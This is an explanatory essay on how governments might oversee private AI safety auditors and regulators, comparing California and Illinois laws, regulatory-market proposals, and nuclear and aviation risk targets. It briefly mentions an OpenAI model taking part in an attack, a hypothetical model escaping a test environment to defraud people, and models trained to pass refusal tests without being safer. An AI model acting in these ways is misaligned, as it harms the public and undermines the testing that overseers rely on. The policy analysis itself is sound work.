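# Government oversight of private AI safety standards, with expert panels and outcome-based targets

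## What does it mean for a government to oversee private safety standards?

Governments have long left parts of safety regulation to private bodies. For example, a legislature decides that household appliances should not electrocute people, engineers on a private committee work out how thick the insulation has to be, and a private laboratory checks the appliances. Government oversight of private safety standards means the powers that public authorities keep over these private bodies, above all the power to choose them and to replace them when they work badly. In artificial intelligence, the private bodies would write safety standards, check companies against them, or both. A body that writes standards is a standard-setter, and one that checks companies against them is a verifier, whatever name a particular law gives it.

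Illinois and California both passed laws in 2026 that give private verifiers a role in AI safety, but most of what those laws need does not exist yet. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but not before 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, gives a government agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how private verifiers can earn official recognition, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

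### Five jobs

The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* defines a regulator as the public body that issues a command, monitors whether firms obey it and penalises those that do not. This definition fits an ordinary agency but is too coarse once private bodies take over some of the work, so it helps to divide that work into five jobs instead.

Someone has to set the goal by deciding which harms count and how much of them the public should put up with. This is a political decision, and engineers have no special claim to make it. Someone then has to write a detailed standard, turning the goal into requirements definite enough that a company can build to them and an outsider can check them. Someone has to test products or companies against the standard, and someone has to enforce it with fines, lawsuits or orders to take products off the market. The fifth job is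 to supervise whoever does the other four. It is easy to overlook because neglecting it has no visible effect for a long time. For example, a careless verifier's certificates look just like a careful one's.

| Job | Direct government regulation | Industry self-regulation | Licensed private regulator | Private verifier, public standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Government | Industry | Government | Government |
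| Write the detailed standard | Government | Industry association | Private regulator | Government |
| Test against it | Government | Companies or their association | Private regulator | Private verifier |
| Enforce it | Government | Industry association | Private regulator, with government behind it | Government |
| Supervise the others | Legislature and courts | Nobody outside the industry | Government | Government |

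The bottom row shows how industry self-regulation differs from the other arrangements. An industry association may write excellent standards and expel members who flout them, but no one outside the industry can make it do either. A licensed private regulator may do just as much of the work, but a government gave it the licence and can take it back. When several such regulators compete for companies' business, the arrangement is called a regulatory market. A private verifier applying a public standard has much less discretion, since it decides only whether a company has met requirements that the government wrote or adopted.

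Actual laws mix these columns. In Illinois, the leading AI companies must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and outside auditors check whether each company has followed its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The auditors are private, and the company being audited writes much of the detailed standard. An auditor can catch a company violating its framework, but it is less clear what the auditor can do if the framework is too weak.

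Proposals differ over who should supervise the verifiers. A discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license and oversee them itself, as DLA Piper (2026) reported. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, while the government would keep the final say over the standards the non-profit applies.

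### The vocabulary of checking

People use the terms in this field inconsistently. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, found "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to expose its faults) treated as synonyms in some places and as quite different things in others. The most consistent definitions come from outside AI, in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations wrote for people who inspect and certify goods of every kind.

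A *standard* is a published set of requirements or methods that many companies can follow, but it isn't binding on its own. A private association can punish members that ignore one, but the National Academies point out that legally binding regulations come from governments. A private standard therefore has the force of regulation only when a public authority gives it that force.

An *audit* gathers information about a product, process or company and judges objectively how far it meets stated requirements. Those requirements have to exist before the audit starts, which is a weak point in AI at present. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the technology trade association NetChoice told legislators that there were no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods for safety audits of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. NetChoice wanted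 the bill to fail, which might be a reason to discount its claim, but the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which identifies real advantages in outside assessment, also describes it as an open technical and policy problem. It says that building an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know is notoriously hard.

*Certification* may follow an audit. It is an outside body's formal statement that what it examined meets the requirements. ISO/IEC calls such a statement a "declaration" when a company makes it about itself. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, but a legislature can attach legal benefits to one, and some campaigners would like it to. Under a plan from the non-profit Fathom, which Axios' *Bill spotlight* described, an AI company could volunteer for certification in a risk area such as children's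 safety and receive protection from some legal risk in return.

*Accreditation* is a similar statement about the verifier: that it is competent and impartial, and works consistently. The accrediting body's authority may come from a government, from contracts or from acceptance in the market. *Designation* is a government's formal recognition that a private body is fit to set standards or to verify, and the government can suspend or withdraw it. Under SB 813, an AI auditor becomes an "independent verification organization" (IVO) when California's Government Operations Agency designates it. The agency must also prepare procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

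The last term, *independence*, is harder to define. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, meaning freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the result. An audit firm that no AI company owns or directs is independent in this sense, but wanting next year's contract could still bias its findings. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who decides which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask and how much of the answer becomes public. A company's own staff are the least independent on this scale, though they usually have the best access. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but still see too little to judge the risk.

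METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the one in the attack. OpenAI does not control METR, but the dictionary definition does not settle whether an investigator that depends on the investigated company for tools on that scale counts as independent. SB 813 sets its own test, based on payment. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

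### Auditing a company and testing a model

A verifier can examine the company or the model, and the two support different conclusions. SB 813 defines an AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. Internal controls are the routines a company uses to make sure its staff follow its policies, such as rules on who signs off a release, who can overrule the safety team and what must be documented. A test, by contrast, follows a set procedure to determine some characteristic of the model itself. For example, a tester might pose as an unhappy thirteen-year-old in several thousand conversations with a chatbot and count the replies that make matters worse.

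California's new law on children's chatbots, SB 1119, requires an auditor to report whether a chatbot's operator has adopted policies that comply with the law and has followed them, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The report must document the tests run on the operator's safeguards, and the auditor has a right to the relevant documents, but these provisions don't expressly require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. The first audits need not take place until 2029, and operators with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

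A developer can therefore have a good file and a bad chatbot. Testing the model can reveal problems that the file leaves out. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how outside testers can also check a developer's result by studying the same question with a different method.

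A test covers only one version of a model, under conditions the tester thought of. Companies change their systems constantly, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Some dangers also lie outside the model's answers. Thieves may steal the model, or the company may use a model internally without ever releasing it, in which case tests of the public product would miss it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by examining one part in isolation. They want auditors to examine both the technology and the organisation around it, which neither an inspection of controls nor a battery of tests can do alone.

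### One chatbot, three kinds of rule

How the government writes a rule also affects what a verifier has to look for. Suppose it wants to protect children who talk to companion chatbots, which are programs people use for friendly or personal conversation. California addressed this in SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager. Raine died by suicide in 2025 after receiving advice from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

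A process-based rule fixes a step that the operator must take. The clearest example in SB 1119 requires chatbots to limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, a setting only a parent can change. An inspector could check this in an afternoon, but the limit may not prevent much harm, since a dangerous exchange may take only five minutes.

A management-based rule directs an organisation to plan towards a public goal while leaving it some freedom over how to get there. Coglianese and Lazer introduced the term in *Management-Based Regulation*. SB 1119 also has a rule of this kind. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children, then take and document measures that reasonably reduce them. The statute does not specify all of those measures. As the National Academies stress, this is still an instruction, because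 it tells managers how to manage. A company must produce the risk assessment even if it has a better idea.

An outcome-based target specifies a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Earlier versions of SB 1119 came close to setting one. They would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk of a covered harm" to a minor (see the successive bill summaries at CalMatters, 2026), but the legislature dropped that duty before passing the bill. The enacted law has a weaker version, which requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from, among other things, encouraging a child to self-harm. Even the dropped duty would have left a court to decide what "unreasonable" meant. A more precise target would include a number. For example, it could require that a chatbot encourage self-harm in no more than one in a million conversations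 with children (a hypothetical figure), though this would still measure bad replies rather than injuries to children.

Enforcement could look much the same for all three kinds of rule. Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, whichever kind of rule the operator broke. The rules differ in who writes the detailed standard and how compliance is tested. The legislature has written the detailed standard for the one-hour limit, so the verifier has almost nothing to judge. For a risk assessment, the operator does much of the writing, and the verifier must decide whether a plausible document reflects serious work. A numerical target may come with no detailed standard at all, and oversight then depends almost entirely on whether somebody can count rare events in children's private conversations.

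## Why let private bodies regulate AI at all?

A government could write the safety rules for AI itself and send its own inspectors, as it does for many other products. The most developed argument for involving private regulators comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments don't know enough to write technical rules for AI, and that industry shouldn't decide the questions of value those rules involve. They conclude that governments should set the goals and license competing private regulators to work out the methods, though one could accept both premises and still doubt this conclusion.

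### The technical deficit

Hadfield and Clark use the term "technical deficit" to mean that AI laws don't specify in enough detail what developers' systems must do. They contrast these laws with Canada's rules for soft toys. A toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then spreads 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. There is no equally definite test for whether an AI system is "fair", "robust" or "explainable". The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their risks, but it doesn't specify how to measure a risk or how much risk is acceptable.

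Governments usually leave such details to private standard-setters. Hadfield and Clark examined the main international management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and found that it consists mostly of procedures. A company must adopt a policy on responsible AI, choose objectives such as fairness, assess its impact on them and keep records. The company still decides what fairness means and how much is enough.

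Legislatures are slow, but Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that they can't fill the gap for a more fundamental reason, which is that most of the knowledge about leading AI models is inside the companies that build them. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, and the chemistry behind a new drug is largely public. But studying a frontier model properly takes expensive computing power, details of how the company trained it and records of how millions of people use it. Even the developers have no reliable science for predicting what a new model will do.

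China complicates the claim that governments lack the technical expertise to regulate AI. A 2024 Chinese standard described by Hadfield and Clark requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first bank and no more than 5% of those sampled from the second. So a government can write detailed technical rules for generative AI, and fairly quickly. But Hadfield and Clark point out that nobody knows how these rules affect the quality and cost of the systems. A developer might also train a model to pass such a test without making it much safer elsewhere. The evidence for a technical deficit is therefore stronger if the term means that governments struggle to write good rules, rather than precise ones.

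### The democratic deficit

Hadfield and Clark object to letting industry write the rules that governments can't. They say this creates a "democratic deficit", because private bodies would make political choices without answering to the public. Standards bodies developed in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to standardise things like screw threads and steel rails, where the public had little at stake beyond a well-functioning market. Even when lives depended on a standard, people agreed about the goal. For example, everyone wanted to prevent explosions when the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836.

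AI standards cover more disputed questions. In 2021 ISO published a report on bias that sets out statistical measures of unfair treatment. Elsewhere, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination, using law and the facts of each case. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022, and the licence forbade them to share the documents.

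One remedy would be to open up the committees. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend voluntary standards that many kinds of participants develop by consensus in an open process. They call this the most promising "second-best" approach because practical constraints rule out ideal governance. Hadfield and Clark reply that opening the process wouldn't solve the problem. People who share a goal can agree on how to achieve it, but people who disagree about how much discrimination or danger to tolerate may never reach consensus, in which case someone with public authority has to decide.

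This reply is convincing for bias and catastrophic risk. It is weaker for narrower problems, such as preventing model theft, where hardly anyone disputes the goal. Mueller and Yoo also have a practical point, since a decent private standard may do more good than a democratic one that is never adopted.

### How a regulatory market would work

In Hadfield and Clark's main example, a government wants to prevent AI models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. It first announces a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed private regulator. It also sets a required outcome, without prescribing the tests. The outcome is high confidence that even the best available attacks on a model's safeguards would not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins.

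Private regulators then apply for licences by showing the government their methods. One might recruit biologists to question the model, and another might train a second AI to search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards. An expert group decides which applicants are good enough and what "high confidence" means in practice. As the group learns more, it can add specific requirements or numbers to the general principle.

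Each developer chooses a regulator, pays it and follows its technical requirements. The regulator can also impose fines with the government's authorisation. A developer in good standing with its regulator is also in good standing with the government, and one that refuses to hire a regulator faces penalties. Because developers can switch, regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on safety, since every licensed regulator has to achieve the same outcome.

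The government then measures the results. For self-driving cars, it could compare accident rates among the clients of different regulators. For banks, it could search random samples of transactions for money laundering. If a regulator's clients fall short, the government can attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or withdraw it.

A regulatory market lets an independent specialist choose the method, whereas an ordinary outcome-based target leaves that choice to the company. Hadfield compares this with FINRA, a private body that regulates securities brokers in the United States under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But FINRA has a monopoly, and the Commission doesn't judge it by outcomes. Hadfield wants several regulators to compete for clients, which should attract money and engineers to develop better methods, including AI systems that monitor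 other AI systems. This competition is meant to remedy the technical deficit. To remedy the democratic deficit, the government is meant to set the outcomes and license the regulators.

### From "superregulation" to a design workshop

The idea predates its application to AI. In *Superregulation*, an early paper about regulating a complex digital economy, Hadfield proposed that governments oversee competing private regulators, approving them and judging them by targets such as accident rates or releases of toxins.

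Clark and Hadfield applied this to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. Their main example was the risk of attacks on the AI in commercial drones. They hoped that experts would leave the big labs to found regulatory start-ups, and imagined OpenAI's own safety and policy team doing so.

Clark and Hadfield pointed to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's certification of its own work before the 737 MAX crashes, as examples of how badly private regulation can go when governments neglect to supervise it. They were more hopeful about legal services in England and Wales, where a public board oversees nine approved regulators of lawyers, and about a medical device scheme in which one private audit of a manufacturer can satisfy regulators in five countries. Participation in the device scheme grew from 222 manufacturers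 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, by which time fourteen auditing organisations had full or probationary recognition.

The medical scheme shows that a market for private auditors can grow quickly, though Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge how well the audits worked. Governments set the standards the auditors apply, and these can be highly prescriptive, so the scheme is better evidence for private verifiers than for private regulators that design their own rules.

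By 2023 Hadfield and Clark were framing their argument around the two deficits, in the first version of *Regulatory Markets*. In April 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto research centre that Hadfield used to direct, gathered 33 experts to work on how to build such a market. They came from government, large technology companies, AI assurance firms, non-profits and universities, according to The Hill Times' *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (2025), an opinion piece about the resulting report.

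According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, which summarises the 2025 report, participants thought that the foundations of regulatory markets were in place but that three areas needed more work. Governments needed clear goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and more responsive procedures. The market needed licensing systems, insurance and clear guidance. Pilot projects had to test the approach in real settings. These are large gaps, because a regulatory market without public goals and licences consists only of companies buying tests.

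The institute's example of progress has the same gap. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, worked with a firm called Armilla AI on an outside evaluation of its customer service AI in two languages. The project shows that companies can already buy such evaluations, but not whether a government could set the outcomes or discipline a bad evaluator.

The idea has since merged with the campaign for independent verification organizations. Hadfield gave the keynote at a workshop on these organizations in Paris in February 2026, according to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*.

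### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) names Hadfield and Clark's work as one of its largest sources of inspiration, but would make participation voluntary for AI companies. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom at the time and later joined the White House science office (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

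Under the plan, a government commission licenses private bodies, which publish their own safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer is protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from a secure test environment and defrauds people.

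Ball offers this bargain because otherwise judges and juries would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever cases happen to reach them. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks developers of general-purpose AI deserve similar protection if they meet a higher standard of care.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No |
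| Why would they comply? | To avoid penalties | To gain protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | Government, before it grants licences | Private bodies at first; legislators could set targets later |
| What happens to clients if a regulator loses its licence? | They need another regulator | They all lose their legal protection |

The biggest difference is who decides what is safe enough. Ball's commission would check whether applicants were competent and independent. Once legislators had enough data, they could add numerical targets, such as a limit on injuries involving certified companies' models. Until then, private bodies would choose the level of safety, which would leave much of the democratic deficit in place. Ball is more worried about a powerful central regulator, which lawyers, doctors and other professions could lobby to hold back AI products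 that compete with them.

The plan interested people who don't share all of Ball's views. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage found it appealing and worth serious consideration in the current political environment. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agreed with the overall vision but saw limits for transformative AI and where national security dominates.

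An essay in The Dispatch pointed out that companies will volunteer only if lawsuits are inconvenient enough to be worth escaping, so improving liability law would make the scheme less attractive. Ball's answer is to let companies compare the two systems and choose. Their choices would show which system suits them, but people injured by their products might prefer the other.

### Could a government hire the experts?

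Both proposals assume that government is badly placed to do this work itself, but governments have already hired people who can test frontier models. Ball concedes in a footnote that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, recruited capable staff despite rigid pay scales and slow hiring, and therefore doesn't count recruitment among the problems unique to government. Brundage and colleagues also give examples of safety problems that developers fixed after government testing, which suggests that these institutes do useful work.

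Hadfield replies that hiring experts isn't enough, because the knowledge they need is inside the companies. But a private regulator is an outsider too. It gets access because its contract, backed by law, obliges the developer to grant it, and a legislature could give public inspectors the same access. In the same essay, Hadfield proposes a step in this direction, which would require developers to register their frontier models and tell the government, in confidence, about the models' size, training data, test results and known risks.

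Companies might still be more candid with a private body. Clark and Hadfield suggest that contracts and intellectual property law would let private regulators handle sensitive data that companies fear giving to a government. This is plausible, but it depends on companies trusting private regulators more than a government, and a government could try to earn that trust with strict confidentiality rules.

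The proponents' better reply is that regulating AI requires inventing new tools. Hadfield and Clark think that even excellent engineers in government would lack the incentives and support to do this, because public bodies are bad at taking financial risks. In 2019 they noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. These figures show how much more money there is in building technology, but not what regulating it would cost. A public institute can also buy tools from private inventors without giving those inventors power over anyone.

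Ball adds that legislatures may fail to fund a public regulator adequately. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has too little money and outdated computer systems, even though both parties support the export controls on AI chips that it enforces. Regulatory markets could face the same problem, since Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need ample funds and their own technical experts to supervise private regulators. They expect this to be easier than supervising companies directly, because a government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. That advantage largely disappears for frontier AI, where only a few companies build the leading models.

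Private regulation might even make public expertise harder to maintain. The Dispatch's essay predicts that governments would have less reason to follow the technology closely or stay in touch with experts, and that lawmakers would grow complacent. Hadfield and Clark would have to answer that a regulatory market depends on capable public supervisors. If so, a government has to build something like a public AI institute whether or not it licenses private regulators.

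### Are there enough regulators to compete?

Hadfield and Clark name several organisations that already test models for AI companies, including the non-profits METR and Apollo Research and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which Deloitte acquired in 2024. They expect that a legal obligation to hire a regulator would attract money from philanthropists and investors, helping these groups grow and new ones form. The prospect of such demand also partly answers NetChoice's complaint that certified auditors don't exist, since few people will train for a profession before it has customers.

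Finding enough customers is a harder problem. In the medical device scheme, there were more than 190 manufacturers for every auditing organisation in August 2018. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition would be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and a real chance of losing them. Hadfield and Clark suggest capping regulators' market shares, making it easy for clients to switch regulators and letting regulators sell their services in many countries. An international market wouldn't help much if the same few developers were dominant everywhere. Competition looks more feasible for recruitment software or AI in banking, where thousands of employers and banks might need a regulator.

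Too little competition would also weaken the government's main threat, which is to withdraw a regulator's approval. Clark and Hadfield write that ten credit rating agencies were approved in 2019, but two dominated the market. Financial rules relied on their ratings so heavily that the government couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw approval. Under Ball's plan, if a regulator lost its licence, all its clients would lose their legal protection, which should discourage companies from choosing a lax regulator. But with only two regulators, the commission might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

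This matters for Hadfield's claim that industry is probably no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones. The claim depends on the fact that a private regulator loses all its business if the government closes it down, so the government must be able to accept the consequences of closing one.

Qualified staff may be scarce too. Ball expects private regulators to recruit from AI companies and worries that these recruits will keep a financial interest in their old employers. Ball suggests several possible remedies, including making recruits sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off boards and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. Each would make regulators more independent but might make them harder to staff.

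### Can a government set the goal and leave the method open?

A regulatory market works best when people can agree on a result, such as fewer road deaths, and don't much care how a company achieves it. It is poorly suited to discrimination, because the method of measuring discrimination can determine who gets a job.

If the law forbids "discrimination" without saying how to measure it, the private regulator that picks the measure makes a political decision, because an AI tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants treats qualified men and women alike, but it selects men at twice the rate of women. A tool that selects 40 men and 40 women has equal selection rates, but it must reject at least 10 qualified men and accept at least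 15 unqualified women.

Hadfield answers that the government can pick the measure itself and set a limit on how much bias it allows. This requires some of the expertise the government supposedly lacks, but less than a private regulator needs, since a legislator can understand the choice between these two tools without knowing how to audit either. The answer works when experts can explain the options in advance, but less well when a choice of values emerges only after the regulators have started designing tests.

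Hadfield and Clark deal with some of these cases by letting governments reject regulators' methods. In their example of facial recognition, some regulators check whether the training data represents different groups, others test the system's results statistically, and one asks panels of people to judge whether the system treats the groups fairly. Each country licenses only the regulators whose methods it trusts. This is sensible, but the government then needs enough expertise to judge methods as well as results.

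The bioweapons example is more troubling. The outcome refers to "high confidence", and the expert group decides how much confidence that is. In effect, it decides how much risk of a mass killing the public should accept. Unlike an ISO committee, the group answers to the government, but voters might never notice that it had made this choice. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring the group to publish the level of risk it proposes to accept, and then voting on that level.

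## How is a safety target written as an outcome?

A legislature that votes on an acceptable level of risk has to make several decisions besides choosing a number. A hypothetical target for self-driving taxis might require that, over any two-year period, they kill or seriously injure no more than half as many people per mile as sober, attentive drivers would on the same roads, and that the government be 95% sure of this. That target involves seven decisions, and changing any of them could change whether a company passes.

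### Seven decisions

The target covers only deaths and serious injuries, so it gives a company little reason to spend money on preventing other harms, such as dented bumpers and blocked ambulances.

A safety target for self-driving cars can be written as a limit on harm per mile, but total harm can still rise if people travel more. Suppose self-driving taxis replaced all other cars, halved the injury rate per mile and were so cheap that people travelled three times as far. Total injuries would rise by half. A limit on total injuries would prevent this increase, but it would also penalise a company for carrying more passengers.

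The level, "half as many", is a judgement about how much danger people should accept in exchange for the taxis' benefits. The population is everyone on the road, but a single average could hide a taxi that protects its passengers at the expense of cyclists, so a government might want a separate limit for each group. The two-year period is a compromise, because a few months of results would depend heavily on luck, while a ten-year average would leave a dangerous taxi on the road for too long.

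The required confidence determines whether uncertainty favors the company or the government. A new taxi company with little data would fail if it had to prove that its taxis are safe, but would pass if the government had to prove that they are dangerous. The baseline matters just as much, since sober, attentive drivers are harder to beat than average drivers, some of whom are drunk.

A government can also set a target without numbers. Hadfield and Clark would accept either a measurable outcome, such as the frequency of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" in self-driving cars. A legislature can adopt a principle before anyone has data, and a regulator can interpret it more strictly as technology improves. But "reasonably low" leaves almost all of the seven decisions to whoever applies it, which brings back the democratic deficit if that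 is a private regulator.

### Nuclear power: from a public goal to a pump

In 1954 the US Congress told regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power, without defining the term. For two decades nobody could calculate how safe a reactor was, so regulators made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of defence. The first method for estimating the risk appeared in 1975. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a committee that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) urged it to set numerical goals, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

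In its 1980 draft, the committee used coal as one baseline. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same output, it proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed deaths from cancer, and preferably fewer than two. The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, counting one accident with a hundred early deaths as worse than a hundred accidents with one early death each.

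Under the final goals the NRC adopted in 1986, an average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. A similar goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes. For example, if 5 in every 10,000 people die in other accidents each year, reactor accidents should add an annual risk of prompt death of at most 5 in 10 million.

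An engineer who is choosing a pump can't do much with that figure. The NRC therefore worked backwards from the health goals to events inside the plant:

- Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.
- If it does happen, the containment building should fail no more than one time in ten.
- Multiplying the two gives at most one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 reactor-years, which NRC staff proposed as a guideline in the 1990s.

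These sub-targets meet the goal for prompt deaths as long as a large early release has at most a 5% chance of killing the average neighbour, since 5% of 1 in 100,000 is 5 in 10 million. The engineer can now ask how often the pump fails, what else has to fail with it before the core overheats, and whether a second pump would bring the total below 1 in 10,000.

Sub-targets can diverge from the goal they serve. The advisory committee wanted each one to be simpler than the level above and consistent with it, without being so strict that it amounted to a new policy. In 1986 the NRC also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". Its staff worked on a definition for years before concluding in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the NRC abandoned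 the effort.

A bigger problem is that these frequencies have to be calculated, because nobody can observe a reactor for 10,000 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but after some recalculation it was only twice as likely. If an estimate can change that much without anyone rebuilding the plant, a company near the limit has an obvious temptation to recalculate.

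Because of the uncertainty, the NRC decided in 1990 that numerical risk objectives should not become licensing requirements. Plants must obey detailed regulations even if their calculated risk is low, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough for plants as a whole.

The goals also don't cover land contamination. An accident that left a city uninhabitable for decades might add little to the health risks that the goals cover, provided everyone evacuated in time. NRC staff raised this gap in 1997 and 2000, and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The commissioners chose to improve the agency's guidance on costs and benefits instead of adding a goal, and the 1986 policy has never changed.

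### Aviation: one failure in a billion hours

Aviation's best-known safety target limits each type of catastrophic system failure to a chance of one in a billion per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this target to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they wanted fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible hazard to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total.

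The FAA now sets a limit for each degree of severity:

| Severity of the failure | Worst typical effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

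This arrangement suits manufacturers because the team responsible for the brakes can meet its own limit without knowing the risk from every other system. Its weakness is the assumption that an aircraft has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. An aircraft with a thousand could meet the limit for each of them and still exceed the original total tenfold.

The FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, apart from a few that the FAA doesn't expect ever to occur. A calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The limits cover equipment but not pilots' mistakes, whose probability the FAA considers infeasible to calculate. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed using them and the other rules have been acceptably safe in service. So the best evidence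 for the target is decades of flying, and a new technology doesn't have such a record.

The nuclear and aviation targets each have a single limit, but a government can also set two. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). In the wide band between these limits, regulators have to use judgement. Two limits reflect uncertainty better than one when the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

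### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain states its safety target for self-driving cars in words rather than numbers. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Great Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and the transport secretary can't authorise any vehicles under the act until it takes effect.

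This is a good division of labour between politicians and engineers. Parliament has chosen the baseline, and it gets another vote once officials have worked out what it means. The phrase is also familiar, because British law already uses it to judge human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

The department published a draft statement in June 2026. It contains ten principles, which mostly describe how a good driver behaves. For example, vehicles should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and take particular care around children and disabled people. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers.

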